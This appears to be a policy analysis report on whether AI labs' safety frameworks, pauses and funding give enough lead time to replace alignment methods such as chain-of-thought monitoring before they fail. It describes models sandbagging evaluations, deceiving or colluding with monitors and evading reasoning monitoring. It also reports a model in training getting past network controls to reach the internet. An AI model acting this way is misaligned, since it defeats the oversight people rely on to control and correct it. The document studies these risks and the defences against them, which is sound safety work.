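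Several of Kahn's sources blamed the loss of Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, so a four-year plan had to survive 16 reviews. If each review had only a 5% chance of ending the team's funding, the team would have had a 44% chance of getting through all of them. When a replacement takes years, the organisation has to keep making the decision to act on a warning, which the previous section treated as a single decision.

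A first version of the tool that the plan depended on appeared before the deadline. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks, and that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Fortune, 2026). An intern is well short of an independent alignment researcher, and the team that meant to build one had disbanded more than two years earlier.

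### Forecasts in OpenAI's safety policies

OpenAI had also begun to use forecasts in a more limited way while Superalignment still existed. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) told a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023 that the company would forecast catastrophic risks so that it could develop protections ahead of time. Twelve days later, OpenAI (2023) wrote in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, that forecasts would help it "develop lead times on safety and security measures". OpenAI explained that many protections take a long time to put in place, so it would study how dangerous capabilities grow with scale and keep an internal "preparedness roadmap".

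Under that policy, OpenAI would act on predicted as well as measured levels of risk. If its models were forecast to reach High, the second-highest level, OpenAI would strengthen its security by the time they reached that level. The Preparedness team would report to OpenAI's leaders and board every month and issue an early warning when necessary.

This is sound planning, but OpenAI intended to forecast mostly what models could do in the world, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A developer who knows when a model will be able to write a working exploit still doesn't know when release testing will stop being informative. The most exact number in the policy is the testing interval, under which OpenAI would repeat its evaluations whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled. At the fivefold annual growth assumed earlier,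 raw training compute doubles about every five months, and effective compute would double sooner.

Forecasts played a smaller role in the next version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI would use them to decide whether to test a model partway through its development. It would start work on safeguards as soon as a model looked likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. If a model was forecast to reach Critical, the highest level, it would need extra protection while still in development.

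In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the High threshold for AI self-improvement serves as an early warning for the Critical threshold. A model reaches High when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research, or when it makes a generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI wrote that large investments in safety and security have to be in place when a model reaches Critical, so it must have made significant progress on them by High. This gives enough warning only if OpenAI can finish the remaining work before models advance from High to Critical. OpenAI did not estimate how long the work or the advance would take.

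OpenAI also listed capabilities that might undermine the safeguards it relied on. One was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Another was the ability to deceive or collude with the systems that monitor it. Both are precursors of method failure. For sandbagging, OpenAI proposed finding a test that overcomes it or assuming a conservative upper limit for what the model can do. For deception or collusion, it would have to show that its safeguards still hold. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary of the changes, OpenAI committed to research on threat models and better evaluations. That research would help it notice when a method is failing, but it is not a plan for developing the next one.

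The most explicit reference to a method failure came in May 2026, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document written to satisfy Californian and European rules. It divides the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. A model in the second tier can reliably evade various detection methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. In the third, monitoring the model and its reasoning text can no longer reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI published these failure thresholds four months before it reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It calls the tiers exploratory and gives no score that would place a model in one of them, so it is unclear what a controllability of 60.9% should have triggered.

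In the same document, OpenAI promises that whenever it accepts a risk, it will write down its justification and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. This promise could be more useful, because if OpenAI keeps it carefully, every release will come with a short forecast of which methods might fail and why. Adding a date and the name of whoever is working on a replacement would turn that record into a research plan.

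### What happened at the Critical threshold

In April 2025 OpenAI's policy did not yet specify what safeguards a model with Critical cybersecurity skills would need. OpenAI committed to halting further development of any such model until it had specified them, and it expected to update the policy before one appeared. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level.

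OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements while the assessment of the model's cyber capabilities was still preliminary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This was a sensible response to uncertain evidence, but the evidence came from testing a model that already existed, so it gave OpenAI almost no lead time.

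OpenAI first wrote in December 2023 that a model at the Critical level would need extra protections during development. Thirty-two months later, its new protections were still unfinished. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements for its research systems. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure environments, and another revision of the policy was still to come.

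Some of this work would have been hard to do sooner. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI tests its closed environments by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of them. OpenAI could not test them against models as capable as Astra before it had Astra. However, it could have isolated its research systems from one another and from the internet at any time.

In the August post, OpenAI said it was slowing down mainly because of the July break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra's skills. Neither was a forecast that a method would fail, but the forecasters would have recommended some of the changes OpenAI made. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. It now required monitoring for all use of Astra with tools, and for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6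 Sol uses tools.

Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which read the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of whatever it covers.

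OpenAI described all this under the heading "Expanding chain-of-thought monitoring". Sixteen days later it reported that Astra's chain of thought was much harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so it was extending its use of the method just as the method was becoming less effective. The detectors partly make up for this because they don't depend on what the model writes, but the investigators that follow up their alerts still read the reasoning text. OpenAI gave the incident and Astra's cybersecurity skills as its reasons for the new system, so the system is weak evidence that anyone had acted on the forecasts about monitorability.

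Release testing had failed in another way the same summer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, saw kinds of misbehaviour that its existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It takes the episode as support for releasing models gradually and learning from the results. The episode shows that a developer can repair a method quickly after a failure, provided the failure is mild enough to recover from.

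### Safety cases and agreed limits

In late September OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning that come closer to planning for alignment methods to fail. Developers would work towards writing safety cases for their training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces this practice to safety-critical industries. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complications. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

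Two of the proposals concern methods whose decline is described earlier in this report. One is that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. The 2025 warning had described that kind of pressure as a danger. The other is that developers should track how often models recognise a test and set the levels at which they would block a run. This would be the kind of alarm Yudkowsky found missing in 2017, with the measurement and the response agreed before anyone knows the result.

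Choosing where to set the limit is difficult. In the worked example on release tests, a developer willing to let a test understate misbehaviour fivefold had to stop trusting it once models suspected a test in 82% of runs. A developer that wanted time to build something better would have to set its limit well below 82%, and would need to know how fast suspicion was growing to decide how far below. Without that growth rate, it could reach the limit before a replacement was ready.

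By November OpenAI had put some of its proposals into practice. It reported that it had introduced safety cases, required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and was evaluating monitorability both during training and before release. It had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. A safety case for a training run has to name the methods it relies on, so a developer writing one before the run would have to ask whether those methods will still work at the end. The answer is a forecast over weeks or months, which can justify stopping a run but comes too late to develop a replacement method that takes two years.

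### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In 2023 METR introduced the idea of writing such rules down, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. In the first version, it committed to retesting its models each time effective compute had grown fourfold, and it aimed to set the tests so that a model that passed would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. If effective compute grew fivefold a year, the tests would come about every ten months and the buffer would last about 13. If it grew tenfold a year, those periods would shrink to about seven and nine months. The buffer lets a developer avoid making an exact forecast, but it protects only against passing the threshold between two tests.

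The policy had some effect on decisions. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the unreleased Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. He delayed the release, and after almost a week of tests the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg's reporting. By then Anthropic expected to reach its next safety level soon and had begun strengthening its safeguards.

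That early work did use a forecast, since Anthropic predicted a threshold and changed its plans before reaching it. But the work concerned protections against theft and misuse, which are quicker to add than a new way of aligning a model. If the protections weren't ready in time, the policy required Anthropic to postpone the release or deliberately weaken the model, Infobae reports. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

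Amodei came closer to meeting the lead-time condition in an April 2025 essay on interpretability. He thought researchers might need five to ten years to develop tools that could reliably diagnose problems inside a model, but that AI systems equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Even if the tools took only five years and the systems arrived at the end of 2027, the tools would be more than two years late. In response, he announced that Anthropic would put more effort into interpretability and aim to detect most model problems by 2027.

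By the conditions above, that is a research plan based on a forecast. It also shows how an organisation can carry on when the condition fails. Amodei kept the date for AI and cut the time he allowed for the tools from at least five years to under three. More staff and money can speed up research that can be split up, but the steps that must be done in order would also have to fit into the shorter period. Anthropic began using interpretability in its pre-release assessments that September, which is progress towards the goal but far from a tool that catches most problems by itself.

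Google DeepMind has been more specific about when a safeguard will no longer be enough. In February 2025 it added two levels of instrumental reasoning to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The levels concern a model's ability to understand its situation and act without being noticed. At the first level, a model might be able to undermine human control if nobody took precautions, and DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of the model's chain of thought as the safeguard. Once a model can reason effectively in ways that such monitoring can't follow, it will need another safeguard, and DeepMind wrote that it was still researching what that should be.

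DeepMind published this forecast of the order of events five months before the warning by Korbak and colleagues. Researchers can use it to plan a sequence of work in which they use monitoring now, measure the skills that would defeat it, and develop a successor in the meantime. But the forecast doesn't include an estimate of how long they have. In late 2026, models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning rose severalfold in a single generation, so a developer could find that it had passed both levels between one model and the next.

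### The pauses of 2026

A developer without enough lead time can try to get more by slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, but for much less time than it takes to replace a method. The table compares their delays with the 24-month replacement time used as an example throughout this report.

| Delay | Length | Share of 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | 1.5% |
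| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks | 2% |
| Anthropic postpones the first stage of training its next model | At least 6 weeks | 6% |
| Anthropic holds back its Mythos model | About 4 months | 17% |
| The "extra year or two" that Amodei has asked for | 1–2 years | 50–100% |

The 11-day halt came after a model in training got past OpenAI's network controls on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI used the two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in to test its research environments by attacking them and to extend its monitoring. Weeks can be enough for repairs and containment measures like these.

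Of the delays in the table that have already begun, Anthropic's looks most like preparation for a future problem. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, quotes Amodei as saying that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company moved the start of training from November to January to improve its security and the alignment of its models, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then.

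Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Before Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic had already disclosed in its October filing for a stock market listing that it had recently put off training a new base model for more than a month. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, but objects that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to continue.

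Amodei announced another measure at the same time, and this one does rest on a forecast. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. He wants a law requiring every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. His reason, which Tech Trenches quotes, is that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future.

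The rule exempts safety work, so for two weeks alignment researchers can use the newest model while their colleagues who build the next one cannot. That is perhaps enough time for a few rounds of experiments like those Anthropic's automated researchers have run, but not enough to validate a new method, which took six months in the earlier example. The blogger objects that the line between safety work and capability work is blurred and that the company draws it.

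These delays are all short because a company that stops for longer than its lead gives up its position, and its rivals will reach the failure threshold anyway. WPXI reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months. A delay still gives the company time to fix its own methods before it reaches the threshold, but any benefit to everyone else depends on its competitors slowing down too.

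Even a short delay would help if it postponed the failure by its full length, but only a long one would change the odds much. Suppose a laboratory began a 24-month replacement when the chain-of-thought warning appeared in July 2025, 14 months before Astra. With the spread of 15 months from the first example, it would have had about a 25% chance of finishing in time. A delay of six weeks would have raised that to 28%, one year to 55% and two years to 82%. Amodei's "extra year or two" is about as long as the delay needs to be, while the delays that companies have made on their own are too short.

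OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Amodei also wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would turn failure thresholds into legal limits, and someone would have to determine what those thresholds are.

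More time helps only if developers spend it on the right work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reads Amodei as believing that good execution and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. If existing methods can be made to work with more care, a delay of a few months might be enough. If they will fail at higher capability levels, a laboratory could spend an entire extra year improving methods it will have to abandon.

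### Funders and independent groups

Funders can pay for methods that nobody needs yet because they don't have to defend a lead over competitors. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that started with about £15 million. The institute argued that today's methods for controlling AI are likely to be insufficient for more capable systems. This forecast of method failure had no date, but it led to a new programme. The fund invited proposals from fields as different as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science, which is reasonable when it is unclear which method will fail first.

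Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, spread its money in a similar way. Early in 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million within five months. The list included models that encode hidden reasoning in their chain of thought, tools for monitoring a model's internal activity, and new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Some of that work would have been relevant to Astra's reasoning text, and the call came out before the prominent warning of July 2025. A funder with 21 areas can support work on a particular failure early without having predicted it, but it will give each area less support than a funder that knew which method was about to fail.

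Christiano's return to the Alignment Research Center was a similar bet on new methods, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew the opposite conclusion from a more pessimistic forecast. It had worked on alignment theory for most of its history, but in January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. The forecast came before the decision and the institute gave it as the reason, so this is as clear an example of an organization using a forecast as Superalignment was.

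It is also the only case in which an organisation compared lead time with replacement time and concluded that no replacement would be ready. The institute then began to argue for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, whereas Amodei, who faced a similar gap in 2025, asked his researchers to work faster. If governments agreed to a halt, every other group working on a replacement would have longer to finish it. If they do not, the institute will have moved people away from research that might have produced a replacement, although it thought that research was unlikely to succeed.
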